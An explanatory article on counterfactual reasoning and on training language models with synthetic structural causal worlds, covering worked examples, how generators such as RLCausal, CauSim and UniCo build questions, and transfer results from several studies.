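# Training AI on synthetic causal worlds to answer real counterfactual questions

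## Why counterfactual answers cannot be checked, and what a synthetic world offers

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a woman with a headache takes an aspirin at noon, and the headache is gone by one o'clock. Would it have gone without the aspirin? Doctors, courts and accident investigators regularly face such questions, and anyone can now ask an AI system one.

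The aspirin question may well have a definite answer. If the state of her body at noon and the events of the next hour determine how an untreated headache develops, then without the tablet hers would either have lifted by one o'clock or not. But she took the tablet, so nobody could observe that hour without it. If an AI system tells her the headache would have lasted until evening, an overseer has no recorded outcome to compare that answer with. A doctor's opinion is only another estimate of the same missing outcome, and if she skips the aspirin next time, she learns about a different headache.

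This is a problem for AI developers, because much of the training of current systems involves comparing their answers with correct ones. Some researchers have therefore turned to synthetic causal worlds, artificial systems whose equations are fully known, so a computer can work out what would have happened in any case under any change. They train AI models on counterfactual questions about those worlds, hoping the skill carries over to questions like the one about the headache.

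### One outcome per case

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave this obstacle its current name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Any unit u, such as a person, a household or a plot of land, has one outcome, Y_t(u), under a treatment t and another, Y_c(u), under a control condition c. The effect of the treatment on that unit, called the individual treatment effect, is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Since the unit gets either t or c, one of the two outcomes is never observed, so the difference can't be calculated. In Holland's example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school has the child's test score at the end of that year, but it will never have the score the same child would have got after a year of the standard programme.

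Even in everyday cases, counterfactual answers rest on assumptions that Holland calls untestable. A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels certain that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland argues that this certainty depends on an assumption about how the light behaves when nobody touches the switch, and that the person would begin to doubt it if the light had been going on and off for no apparent reason. The lack of a test hardly matters for a light switch, because the assumption is very safe, but it matters a lot for headaches, which often go away without treatment.

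Randomized trials get round the problem, but only for groups. If E is the average over a population, the average of the individual differences equals the difference between two averages, E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), and a trial can estimate the two averages on the right from different people. Their difference is the average treatment effect. No similar algebra gives the variance of the effects or the probability that a treatment harms someone rather than helping, both of which *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) counts as inaccessible. In *Structural counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) gives a case close to the aspirin example, asking what fraction of the patients who took a treatment and recovered would not have recovered without it. No experiment can measure this, because nobody can test the same patients both with and without the treatment. An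 overseer with trial data can therefore check an AI's claim about what aspirin does to headaches on average, but not its claim about this woman.

### Structural causal models and the ladder of causation

For a counterfactual to have a definite answer, something has to settle what would have followed from the change. In Pearl's theory that something is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four ingredients: a set V of variables inside the model, a set U of background variables outside it, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

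v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes within the model and u_i for its background factors. The function is the variable's mechanism, and u_i is its noise term. "Noise" does not mean measurement error here. It covers the unobserved factors that make one case differ from another, and a patient's DNA is one of the examples that Bareinboim and colleagues mention. Once every noise term has a value, the mechanisms fix everything else, both as things went and as they would have gone after a change.

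A causal graph is a drawing of the same model without the numbers. An arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, and a two-headed arrow joins variables whose noise terms are related. Many structural causal models share one graph. For example, an arrow from aspirin to headache shows that the drug may affect the headache, but does not show how much or for whom.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest, association, concerns what goes with what. His example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn from its sales records without any causal knowledge. The second level, intervention, concerns what an action does. It is written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone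 sets X to x. The highest level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in this case, given what did happen. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which typically look forward to the outcome of an action, from counterfactual questions, which look back at events that have already occurred.

The answer differs at each level in an example adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues, in which a small clinic offers two treatments, A and B. The only noise term is the patient's age, scaled from 0 to 1 and evenly distributed. The physicians give A to patients aged 0.8 and above, and B to everyone else. A patient on A recovers if their age is below 0.4, and a patient on B recovers if it is below 0.2.

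| Level | Question about the clinic | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many of the patients who received each treatment recovered? | A: none. B: 25% |
| Intervention | How many would recover if the clinic gave everyone the same treatment? | A: 40%. B: 20% |
| Counterfactual | This patient received B and did not recover. Would A have worked? | Yes, with probability one third |

Someone who read only the clinic's records would wrongly choose B. A is the better treatment, but it looks useless because only the oldest patients receive it. The counterfactual question is about one patient, for whom B failed. That patient's age must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and A would have cured those below 0.4, a third of that range. The true answer for any single patient is yes or no, and a probability is needed only because the record omits the age.

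A trial could establish the interventional answers but would not be enough for the counterfactual one. According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, only someone who has the structural equations, or at least knows some of their properties, can calculate counterfactual quantities.

### A counterfactual worked through

The calculation itself takes three steps: abduction, intervention (which Pearl calls action) and prediction. Consider a causal model with two equations:

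X := U_X

Y := 2X + U_Y

The sign := means that the right-hand side sets the value of the left. The two noise terms are independent and have mean zero. Let X be the hours a student practises each week above or below the usual amount, and let Y be the student's exam mark above or below the class average. One student practised an hour more than usual and scored five marks above average, so X = 1 and Y = 5. What would the student have scored with the usual amount of practice?

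1. Abduction infers the noise from what happened. The second equation reads 5 = 2 × 1 + U_Y, so U_Y = 3. Whatever else sets this student apart was worth three marks.
2. Intervention changes the chosen variable and leaves the rest alone. The equation X := U_X gives way to X := 0, while U_Y stays at 3.
3. Prediction computes the outcome in the altered model: Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The student would have scored three marks above average. If a teacher instead sets the usual amount of practice for a new student, about whom the school knows nothing, there is no past result from which to infer the noise, U_Y. The best available value is its mean, 0, so the expected mark is 2 × 0 + 0 = 0. Both questions put X = 0 into the same equations, but the counterfactual answer is 3 and the interventional answer is 0 because only the counterfactual uses abduction, which infers the student's noise from a past result.

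A test can therefore use counterfactual wording and still pose an interventional question. If the exam problem had stated that U_Y = 3, the solver could have calculated the answer without first inferring U_Y. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that many earlier tests of AI models had this flaw. The tests asked what would have happened if some input had been different, but they hid nothing, so forward calculation was enough to solve them.

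The student example is simplified in that an hour of practice adds two marks for everybody. A trial that measured the average effect would therefore also give the effect on this student, and subtracting 2 from 5 gives 3 with no further knowledge of the equations. Pearl notes that in linear systems generally, experiments that can estimate the effect of an action can also estimate the matching counterfactual. If practice helped some students more than others, an average effect of two marks would not be enough to determine this student's alternative mark.

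### Training where a computer can calculate the answer

Much of the work on synthetic causal worlds concerns large language models, which developers first train on vast amounts of text to predict how it continues, and then train further for particular skills. Two methods of further training matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers or worked solutions, which a person or a stronger model must supply. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts each problem itself, and an automatic check rewards the attempts that end in the correct answer. This requires a known answer to each problem but no worked solution.

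Developers have no verified answers to real counterfactual questions. They could use expert judgments instead, but a model trained on those learns to agree with the experts even when they are wrong. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) describe the difficulty as a scarcity of labels, since data on interventions are limited and costly, and data on individual counterfactual outcomes do not exist. They write structural causal models as computer programs, which can be run to answer any causal question about the worlds they describe. Vashishtha and colleagues use short pieces of code with one hidden quantity. They show a language model the code's output for one input, and the model has to work out what the output would have been for a different input with the hidden quantity unchanged. Developers can produce thousands of such questions and check the answers automatically.

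The proposal is therefore to train AI on questions whose answers a computer can calculate, and to rely on transfer, meaning success on questions that differ in kind from those used in training. Real counterfactual questions call for two abilities, and separating them makes it clearer how much transfer the proposal needs.

Computing a counterfactual answer is hard even when the causal model is given. Astorga and colleagues give the example of a drug that acts on a tumour through a chain of intermediate steps. The solver knows every mechanism but still has to infer the patient's hidden condition from what happened, then trace the change through the whole chain. This gets harder as the number of variables grows.

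The other ability is finding the right causal model for a real situation, such as the woman's headache, where no equations are given. This means deciding which variables matter, which of them affect which, by what equations, and how the noise varies from case to case. In the training schemes of both Astorga and Vashishtha, the language model receives the causal model as part of the question, so it gets little direct practice at finding one.

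A solver can easily have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose that an hour of practice actually adds one mark, not two. The student with X = 1 and Y = 5 then has U_Y = 4, and would have scored 4 with the usual practice. A solver who believes the two-mark equation will carry out all three steps correctly and answer 3. No one could detect the error from that student's record alone. Results from many students could reveal a wrong slope, though there are proofs that even unlimited data may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question.

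Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026), in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, explain that the three-step method assumes a known structural causal model and error-free measurements. They relaxed these assumptions in simulations of chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow very quickly. When the equations had the right form but slightly wrong parameters, estimates of what had actually happened could stay accurate while the counterfactual predictions became severely unreliable. Chaotic systems are an extreme case, and many practical questions concern steadier ones, but the result is still a reason not to trust a causal model's counterfactuals just because the model fits the facts.

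Opinions about the proposal differ mainly over how much practice at computing can help when the causal model is unknown. Some people think abduction, intervention and prediction form a general procedure that a language model can learn in artificial settings and apply elsewhere. Others expect a network trained on enough different worlds to handle the real one as another case of the same kind. Critics object that real questions lack the structure synthetic worlds supply. They can cite the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) connects with the strict separation of the ladder's three levels. A fourth group would instead train models to recognise when the available data and assumptions leave a counterfactual undetermined, and to answer accordingly.

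## How synthetic causal worlds are built and their counterfactuals computed

A model trained on synthetic causal worlds can practise only what their designers put into them. RLCausal is a convenient example. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built it for *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, to study when RLVR produces skills that extend beyond the training questions. Each RLCausal problem describes a world of ten variables, each either 0 or 1, and asks how likely one variable is to take each value. A program generates the worlds, questions and answers.

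### Drawing a world and a question

The program starts with the causal graph. It picks a random number from one to ten and creates that many variables with no causes in the graph. Then it adds variables one at a time until there are ten, giving each new one one or two direct causes picked at random from the variables already there. Since arrows run only from older variables to newer ones, the graph contains no loops. Finally, it shuffles the variables' names. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method for a larger collection called UniCo, and explains that without the shuffle a model could guess the direction of causation from the numbering.

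The program next sets each variable's mechanism by drawing a random probability between 0 and 1 for each combination of values that the variable's direct causes can take. A variable with two direct causes has four of these probabilities, and a variable with none has one. Lu and colleagues attach a separate noise term to each probability, which works like the toss of a biased coin. The program draws all of a variable's noise terms at the outset, and the direct causes determine only which term sets the variable's value.

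A world with two variables shows how this works. While a gardener is on holiday, her neighbour may water her plant. Three coins are tossed to determine what happens. A fair coin decides whether the neighbour waters the plant. A "wet" coin, which lands on "survives" 80% of the time, decides whether the plant lives if it is watered, and a "dry" coin, which lands on "survives" 40% of the time, decides whether it lives if it is not. If the neighbour waters the plant, the wet coin gives the actual outcome, and the dry coin, which was also tossed, gives the outcome there would have been without water.

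Once the world is complete, the program samples a question about a randomly chosen target variable. An association question also includes one observed value, an intervention question includes one forced value, and a counterfactual question includes one of each. For a counterfactual, the program first chooses the variable to change and then takes the observation from a variable downstream of it, so the solver has to reason back from an effect. The observed value comes from a run of the world, which guarantees that it is possible. In the plant's world, for example, the gardener comes home to a living plant and does not know whether the neighbour watered it. The question is whether the plant would have survived if the neighbour had not watered it.

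For each level of the ladder, Lu and colleagues generate 8,000 training questions from 80 worlds and 8,000 test questions from 200 different worlds. They count an answer as correct if its probability is within 0.01 of the calculated one. On many questions, the observation and the change make no measurable difference to the target after rounding. They leave these questions out of their main analysis because a solver could ignore the observation and the change and still be right.

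### Calculating the answer

The most direct way to answer the gardener's question is to list every way the coins could have landed, cross out the ones that contradict the observation, and rerun the rest without water. Three coins can land in eight ways, and in four of them the plant survives.

| Neighbour waters? | Dry coin | Wet coin | Probability | Alive without water? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | survives | dies | 0.04 | Yes |
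| No | survives | survives | 0.16 | Yes |
| Yes | dies | survives | 0.24 | No |
| Yes | survives | survives | 0.16 | Yes |

The four probabilities add up to 0.60, and the rows marked "Yes" add up to 0.36, so the probability that the plant would have survived without water is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6. This is higher than the 0.4 for a new plant that nobody waters, because a plant that is still alive is more likely to be one that could do without water.

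Listing every combination becomes impractical in larger worlds. A ten-variable RLCausal world can have as many as 35 coins, which can land in about 34 billion ways. Lu and colleagues use a twin network instead, as do Dai and colleagues for their counterfactual questions. A twin network contains two copies of the world, the first for what happened and the second for what would have happened, and the same noise terms feed both. The solver makes the change only in the second copy, by cutting the arrows into the altered variable and setting its value. It can then answer the counterfactual question by computing an ordinary conditional probability in the combined graph, which is the probability of the target in the second copy given what was observed in the first.

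For the plant, the factual copy contains "watered" and "alive", and the twin contains "watered*" and "alive*". The solver sets watered* to "no" and computes the probability of alive* given alive.

1. With watered* set to "no", alive* depends only on the dry coin. The task is to find how likely it is that this coin shows "survives", given that the real plant lived.
2. If the dry coin shows "survives", the real plant lives when the neighbour stays away, or when the neighbour waters it and the wet coin also shows "survives". That has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the dry coin shows "dies", the plant needs both the water and a good wet coin, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
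3. The dry coin shows "survives" 40% of the time, so the two cases have weights 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The answer is again 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6.

The middle step saves work by handling the neighbour and the wet coin together and carrying forward only two totals. RLCausal's solver does this throughout, using variable elimination, which sums over one variable at a time. The result is exact, but no known method is fast on every graph, and Lu and colleagues use only two-valued variables to keep the calculation quick. They measure difficulty by the number of nodes in the graph that are relevant to the question. The maximum is 30 for counterfactuals and 10 for the other two levels, largely because of the second copy.

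Both methods give 0.6 because they use the same three coins, but a different arrangement of the noise would change the answer. When Astorga and colleagues convert published probability tables into programs, they use a single random number for each variable. For the plant, one number between 0 and 1 would represent everything except watering that affects its survival. An unwatered plant lives if the number is below 0.4, and a watered plant lives if it is below 0.8. The survival rates are unchanged, so no trial of watering could distinguish this world from the one with coins. Yet the probability that the gardener's plant would have lived without water is now 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. The counterfactual has a definite answer in a synthetic world because the designer chooses how the noise is arranged.

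### When several answers are valid

The gardener's evidence fits four noise settings, and RLCausal handles this by asking for a probability. Other designers ask for the outcome itself and must decide what to do when more than one outcome is possible.

Vashishtha and colleagues create such cases on purpose. Many of their training programs end by dividing the result by some number and returning only the remainder, so that several hidden values lead to the same output. Suppose a program multiplies its input x by a hidden whole number r between 1 and 6, then returns the remainder after division by 6. If it returned 4 when x was 2, r could be 2, since 2 × 2 = 4, or 5, since 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 4. Had x been 3 instead, the program would have returned 0 if r is 2 and 3 if r is 5, so both answers are valid.

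Vashishtha and colleagues require the whole set. Their stricter score, exact match, gives credit only for "0 and 3", and they use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They also report F1, which gives partial credit, so an answer of 0 alone would score two thirds. Astorga and colleagues accept any member of the set, so either 0 or 3 alone would earn full marks.

A model that tries r = 2, sees that it fits and looks no further will always satisfy the rule that accepts any valid answer, whereas exact match requires it to find every outcome that the evidence allows. The lenient rule made little difference to Astorga's main results, because nearly all of those experiments use questions with only one valid answer. The model must also give the value of every variable in the altered world, which makes a lucky guess less likely. However, the checker stops listing noise settings after a fixed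 number, so it might miss a valid answer in a very large world.

Neither rule depends on how likely the answers are. Even if r were 2 in 99 of 100 cases, the valid set would still be 0 and 3. Someone asking about a real headache would usually want to know which outcome was more likely, and of these formats, only a probability, as in RLCausal, provides that.

### Symbols, code and stories

The same problem can come in different forms. Dai and colleagues write most of theirs in three, and the plant problem shows how they differ. In symbols, with W for watered and S for survives, it looks like this:

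- W → S
- P(W = 1) = 0.5
- P(S = 1 | W = 0) = 0.4 and P(S = 1 | W = 1) = 0.8
- Given that S = 1, what is the probability that S would have been 1 if W had been 0?

As code, it becomes a short program that tosses the coins, runs the real world, and throws away any run that doesn't match the observation:

```python
def trial(rng):
    watered = rng.random() < 0.5
    dry_coin = rng.random() < 0.4
    wet_coin = rng.random() < 0.8
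    alive = wet_coin if watered else dry_coin
    if not alive:
        return None
    return dry_coin
```

The answer is then the fraction of returned values that are True. The problem could be written as a story: "Half the time, Ana's neighbour remembers to water her fern while she is away. The fern survives 80% of the time with water and 40% without. Ana comes home to a healthy fern. How likely is it that the fern would have survived if her neighbour had forgotten?"

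Only the code specifies how the noise is arranged. The symbolic and story versions give only probabilities, which are compatible with both 0.6 and two thirds. Dai and colleagues print a complete four-variable problem in all three forms, and it has the same ambiguity. Its code version uses separate coins, which lead to an answer of about 0.19. Someone who read the symbolic version and assumed one random number per variable would get about 0.12 and be marked wrong, despite making no error in reasoning.

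Dai and colleagues use a passage from a news report, an encyclopedia article or a story summary as background for each story. One language model matches each variable to an event in that setting, and another writes the narrative. This adds variety, but it can also add mistakes. In their printed example, about a dispute between a government and a bishop, the story first gives a 40% chance that the government removes the bishop during quiet times, whether or not he repeats his remarks. It then gives an 80% chance if he does repeat them. The symbolic version shows that 80% is the intended figure. The researchers found no faults when they checked 50 UniCo questions by hand, so such mistakes may be rare.

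The form of a problem also affects how hard it is for models. Before any causal training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 35.4% of UniCo's symbolic questions, 19.8% of those written as stories and 16.1% of those written as code. Part of the gap arises because 1,500 of the symbolic questions are easier yes-or-no questions about graphs, which have no story or code version. Without them, the symbolic score is about 28%, still well above the other two.

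Vashishtha and colleagues use another method to turn calculations into stories. They start with a chain of everyday calculations, such as the bill for an office party, and leave one amount out of the text, perhaps a service fee. The reader has to work out the fee from the total before calculating what a different order would have cost. If changing the hidden amount would not change the answer, the researchers generate a new problem.

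### Worlds written by language models

A random generator like RLCausal's produces variables with no subject matter. Astorga and colleagues instead have language models write structural causal models as Python programs, some about medicine and some about made-up words. A language model can use information about a field from its training and turn existing written knowledge into a world that a computer can run.

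Language models make many mistakes when they write a large world in one go. Astorga and colleagues asked two models to write a connected world of 20 variables, 100 times each. GPT-5 succeeded 50 times, and most of its failures had the wrong number of variables. A much smaller Qwen model succeeded 5 times, and 75 of its attempts produced disconnected worlds.

The CauSim system therefore builds a world one variable at a time. It starts with a very small program, such as a single variable A equal to twice its noise term. A language model then receives a summary of the current world and proposes one new variable, for example a variable B that depends on A, and names its direct causes and effects. A separate call to the model writes the code for B and rewrites any existing mechanism that B affects. This call receives only the parts of the program that the change touches, so the task stays small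 as the world grows. Ordinary software then checks that the program runs, that the graph is connected and has no loops, and that each variable has its own noise term. If a check fails, the model tries again.

As the worlds got larger, this method held up better than one-shot writing for both models. The smaller model was allowed three tries per call, which favours a method that makes many calls, but GPT-5 had only one try per call and still did better step by step. The researchers also had the smaller model convert three existing sources into programs: the NIH Stroke Scale, which doctors use to score the severity of a stroke, and two published probability networks about lung disease. They compared the results with versions that GPT-5 had written and the researchers had checked.

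| Source | Correct out of 100, step by step | Correct out of 100, in one go |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Stroke Scale | 52 | 20 |
| Asia network | 84 | 69 |
| Cancer network | 74 | 51 |

Of the three, only the Stroke Scale starts as ordinary written rules, and the model got it wrong almost half the time even when working step by step. CauSim's automatic checks cover form rather than content. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that a world can pass them all and still be unrealistic or nearly the same as many others.

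### Earlier designs

Researchers first used synthetic causal worlds mainly to test AI systems rather than train them. CLadder (2023) has about 10,000 questions from all three levels of the ladder. The questions are short stories based on a hand-picked set of small causal graphs, and some are about invented things such as "zuph" and "uvzi". A causal-inference program calculated the answers. CaLM (2024) is a broader set of tests, with many kinds of question about interventions and counterfactuals. CounterBench (2025) has 1,200 counterfactual questions about chains of made-up events.

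Even calculated answers can be wrong. Dai and colleagues examined 50 questions each from CLadder and CaLM, and found faults in eight of the CLadder questions and four of the CaLM questions. In one CLadder problem, 52% of cases are zuph. The chance of uvzi is 58% for those cases and 23% for the rest. The overall chance of uvzi is therefore 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23, or about 41%, but the answer key lists uvzi as more likely than not. More often, the fault was in the wording or a missing number that the solver needed.

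Other researchers used simulated physical scenes, where a physics engine replaces written equations. CLEVRER pairs short videos of colliding objects with questions, including what would have happened without one of the objects. In CoPhy, a system sees blocks or balls in motion and has to predict the outcome from a changed starting arrangement. Masses and friction are invisible in a still picture, so the system has to infer them from the first run, which is abduction. CausalWorld simulates a three-fingered robot that pushes and stacks blocks. Researchers can change properties such as an object's weight or size and see whether the robot can still do its task, so CausalWorld mainly tests intervention.

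### What the generators usually leave out

Most of the text-based generators exclude hidden common causes. In RLCausal, one variable can affect several others, but the problem always lists that variable, and the noise terms are independent. Astorga and colleagues also instruct their language models to keep the noise terms independent. CoPhy is a partial exception, because hidden conditions such as gravity can affect several objects at once. Real situations often have hidden common causes, as in the clinic with treatments A and B, where age affected both the treatment and the recovery but was missing from the records.

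The worlds in RLCausal, UniCo and CauSim also lack feedback, because all three forbid loops. For example, a wilting plant may prompt the neighbour to water it, which then stops the wilting. A designer could represent this with separate variables for each day, such as wilting on Monday and watering on Tuesday, but ten variables would cover only a few days.

Finally, the variables are always precisely defined. In RLCausal and UniCo each one has exactly two values, and even in UniCo's stories each one stands for a definite event with stated odds. But when people ask whether a plant would have done better if the neighbour had looked after it properly, someone has to decide what counts as doing better and what proper care would have involved before calculating an answer.

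## The case that counterfactual reasoning is a general procedure that training can teach

Counterfactual reasoning follows the same three steps (abduction, intervention and prediction) whether the question is about a plant, a drug or an exam mark. Some researchers conclude that a language model can learn these steps wherever practice examples are easy to produce and then use them on any subject, much as a child who learns subtraction with apples can later use it with money.

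Vashishtha and colleagues call the steps of counterfactual reasoning core cognitive skills and argue that a model can learn them from code and apply them in fields where training data are scarce. Dai and colleagues aim for a "universal causal reasoner" that would recognise a causal problem in any form. Astorga and colleagues train on variables with meaningless names so that any improvement is less likely to come from prior knowledge of a field.

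One of Vashishtha's word problems shows the appeal of treating counterfactual reasoning as a general procedure. Ravi orders six catering trays for an office lunch at $68 each. The caterer takes 14% off the price of the trays, then adds an unstated service fee per tray, and the bill comes to $353.88. The question is what eleven trays would have cost. Six discounted trays cost $350.88, so the fee must be the other $3.00, or 50 cents a tray. Inferring the fee is abduction, changing six trays to eleven is the intervention, and the prediction is a bill of $648.78. A programmer could write the same problem as the function 58.48x + rx, where x is the number of trays and r is the hidden fee. The steps would be the same if x were a dose and r were a patient's sensitivity to the drug, provided the equation still held.

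The first step is hard for many models. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of these word problems when the text gave the hidden amount, but 68.6% when it did not. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 60.4% to 39.0%.

### Larger and unfamiliar structures

Before anyone tried to train the full procedure in this way, *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn a single causal rule from examples. One of the rules tested was transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The team trained a network of 67 million parameters, very small by current standards, from scratch, so it had no earlier exposure to the rule. The training set contained about 175,000 examples, each consisting of the arrows in a chain of three to six variables and a question about whether one variable caused another.

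The researchers then tested the network on graphs unlike any in its training. On branching graphs of 12 variables, it answered about 70% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for GPT-4. When all the training chains ran in one direction, it scored only 62%. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on transitivity and tested it on Corr2Cause, which asks what causal relations follow from a list of correlations. The model's F1 score, which here penalises both missed relations and false ones, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, but its accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%.

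These questions are about graphs, and there is no noise to infer. The results show that a model can learn a causal rule from examples and apply it to larger structures, but the questions do not involve counterfactuals.

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on short programs with if-else branches and one hidden number. They used either SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions or RLVR with 24 attempts at each problem.

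The tests included longer if-else programs, programs with three hidden numbers, and programs with while-loops, which repeat instructions as long as a condition holds. The training problems contained no loops. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for the 7-billion-parameter model, with OpenAI's o4-mini for comparison.

| Model | If-else | Longer if-else | Several hidden numbers | While-loops |
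|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| After SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| After RLVR | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

SFT did almost as well as RLVR on the familiar programs but fell behind as the structure changed. RLVR improved every score for every size of model. It also raised scores on word problems like Ravi's, even though the models had trained only on code, and larger models gained more. SFT did not help on the word problems. Vashishtha and colleagues say SFT lowers accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but that is a little too strong, because SFT improved scores on tasks with several hidden numbers for all three model sizes.

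The while-loop result is the weakest part of the case. RLVR more than doubled the model's score on these problems, but the model still got more than nine in ten wrong.

In one problem from the model's test set, a program keeps two totals, both starting at zero, and runs x rounds, numbered from 0. In each round it adds a hidden number r plus the round number to the first total, and twice the round number to the second. If the first total is then larger than the second, it subtracts 5 from the first. After the last round it adds the totals, divides by 5 and rounds down. The program returned 36 with x = 10, and the task is to find what it would have returned with x = 8 and the same r. The hidden number must be 9, since 8 would have given 35 and 10 would have given 37, so the answer is 23. Solving this by hand may require working through ten rounds for each candidate value of r, and a single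 slip can make the answer wrong.

### A sound plan with faulty arithmetic

A model's failures on loops need not be evidence against a general procedure if the model knows the steps but makes calculation errors. Vashishtha and colleagues looked for this pattern in the models' written reasoning. They had o4-mini grade each solution from 1 to 5 on planning (whether it went through the three steps in order) and separately on execution (whether the calculations were right).

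Larger untrained models were better at execution but not at planning. The 7-billion-parameter model had higher planning scores than the 32-billion one on three of the four code tests. After SFT, planning was good on familiar problems but dropped on unfamiliar ones, where the models tended either to assume a value for the hidden number because the problem looked too complex, or to split the problem into more and more cases without making progress. The RLVR models had the highest planning scores on every test, but their execution scores dropped sharply on while-loops and on programs with several hidden numbers.

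This is probably the best evidence in the study that something general carried over. However, the grading instructions favour one method. A solution gets top marks for planning if it works backwards from the output to the hidden number and then forwards to the new answer, and the lowest mark if it starts by trying every possible value of the hidden number. Yet trying every value and keeping those that fit is a valid form of abduction. It was the first method used above to solve the gardener's problem, CauSim's checker uses it to find valid answers, and it may be the most sensible approach for the loop program. The planning scores therefore partly measure whether a model uses the researchers' preferred method, and a low score doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the question.

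### From nonsense words to medicine

Transfer to a new subject is closer to what the proposal needs. Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on worlds whose variables had invented four-letter names. The model attempted each question, a checker ran the world's program to identify the correct solutions, and the model trained on those. Training in stages, from worlds of two variables up to eight, worked better than training only on the smallest or only on the largest worlds.

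The researchers then tested the model on new nonsense worlds and on medical worlds. All of these worlds were written as code and had up to ten variables. Half of the 6,000 questions in each set were counterfactual, and the rest were about interventions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Nonsense worlds | Medical worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before causal training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
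| Qwen2.5-3B, after causal training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no causal training | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, no causal training | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5, no added causal training | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The trained model's score on medical worlds rose by 12.8 points, even though its training included none. On counterfactual questions about nonsense worlds, it came within a point of GPT-5.5, a far stronger model overall. A Llama model of similar size also improved on both kinds of world, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

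The medical gain was only about half the gain on nonsense worlds. Every model without the causal training did better on medicine than on nonsense worlds, perhaps because familiar words help or because the medical programs are simpler. The trained model did 8 points worse on medicine than on nonsense worlds, so some of what it had learned must have been specific to the nonsense worlds. Qwen3-4B, a newer model that is only slightly larger, beat the trained model on medicine without any causal training.

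Another of Astorga's experiments suggests that models need to learn more than the three steps. An ordinary program generated two further sets of nonsense worlds with much simpler mechanisms. Each variable with direct causes combined them with its noise term using the logical operation OR in one set and XOR in the other. Counterfactual questions in these worlds require the same three steps. The researchers trained models on each set and tested them on counterfactual questions from four outside sources, one based on school mathematics problems and three on published probability networks. The average score was 10.8% before training, 11.2% after training on the OR worlds and 12.0% after training on the XOR worlds, compared with 18.2% after training on worlds written by a language model.

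If practice at the steps were enough, the simple worlds should have helped nearly as much as the richer ones. But much of the difference comes from questions about the Asia network of lung disease, where the model trained on the richer worlds scored 23% and the other two scored 4% and 5%. On the school mathematics problems, all three kinds of training helped, and the scores were within about two points of each other.

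### From one form to another

Dai and colleagues tested whether training on problems written as symbols, code or stories helps a model solve the same kind of problem in another form. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 UniCo questions, either all in one form or in a mixture. Training on one form raised accuracy on that form by 20.4 percentage points on average, but on the other two by only 7.6 points, so well over half the gain did not transfer.

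Supporters of the general view can reasonably reply that a model must read a problem before it can apply any procedure. Someone good at subtraction may still be unable to check a bill in a foreign language. The remedy would be to train on many forms, and mixed training did work better. It produced an average gain of 23.7 points across forms and levels of the ladder, while specialised training averaged 19.2, even when the test matched the speciality.

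Astorga and colleagues found much easier transfer from code to prose. They tested models on medical worlds described in English. Averaged over worlds of one to ten variables, accuracy was 12.3% before training, 19.4% after training on nonsense worlds in English and 30.9% after training on nonsense worlds in code. Training on code and then on English raised accuracy to 34.4%.

The two results may differ because "English" means a different kind of text in each. A typical CauSim description names a function, lists its inputs and states what it returns for each value, so it is almost a program written in words. In UniCo's stories, the reader has to work out which sentence corresponds to which variable. A question from a patient or a lawyer would look more like a UniCo story, and would usually also leave out the probabilities.

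### Other researchers' tests

A model that has only learned the habits of one generator is less likely to pass tests written by other researchers. Dai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three small models on 66,603 UniCo questions of 18 types, from simple probabilities to counterfactuals. Qwen3-8B's score on UniCo's own test questions rose from 25.1% to 53.0%. On the question type closest to the gardener's, it rose less, from 20.6% to 34.7%.

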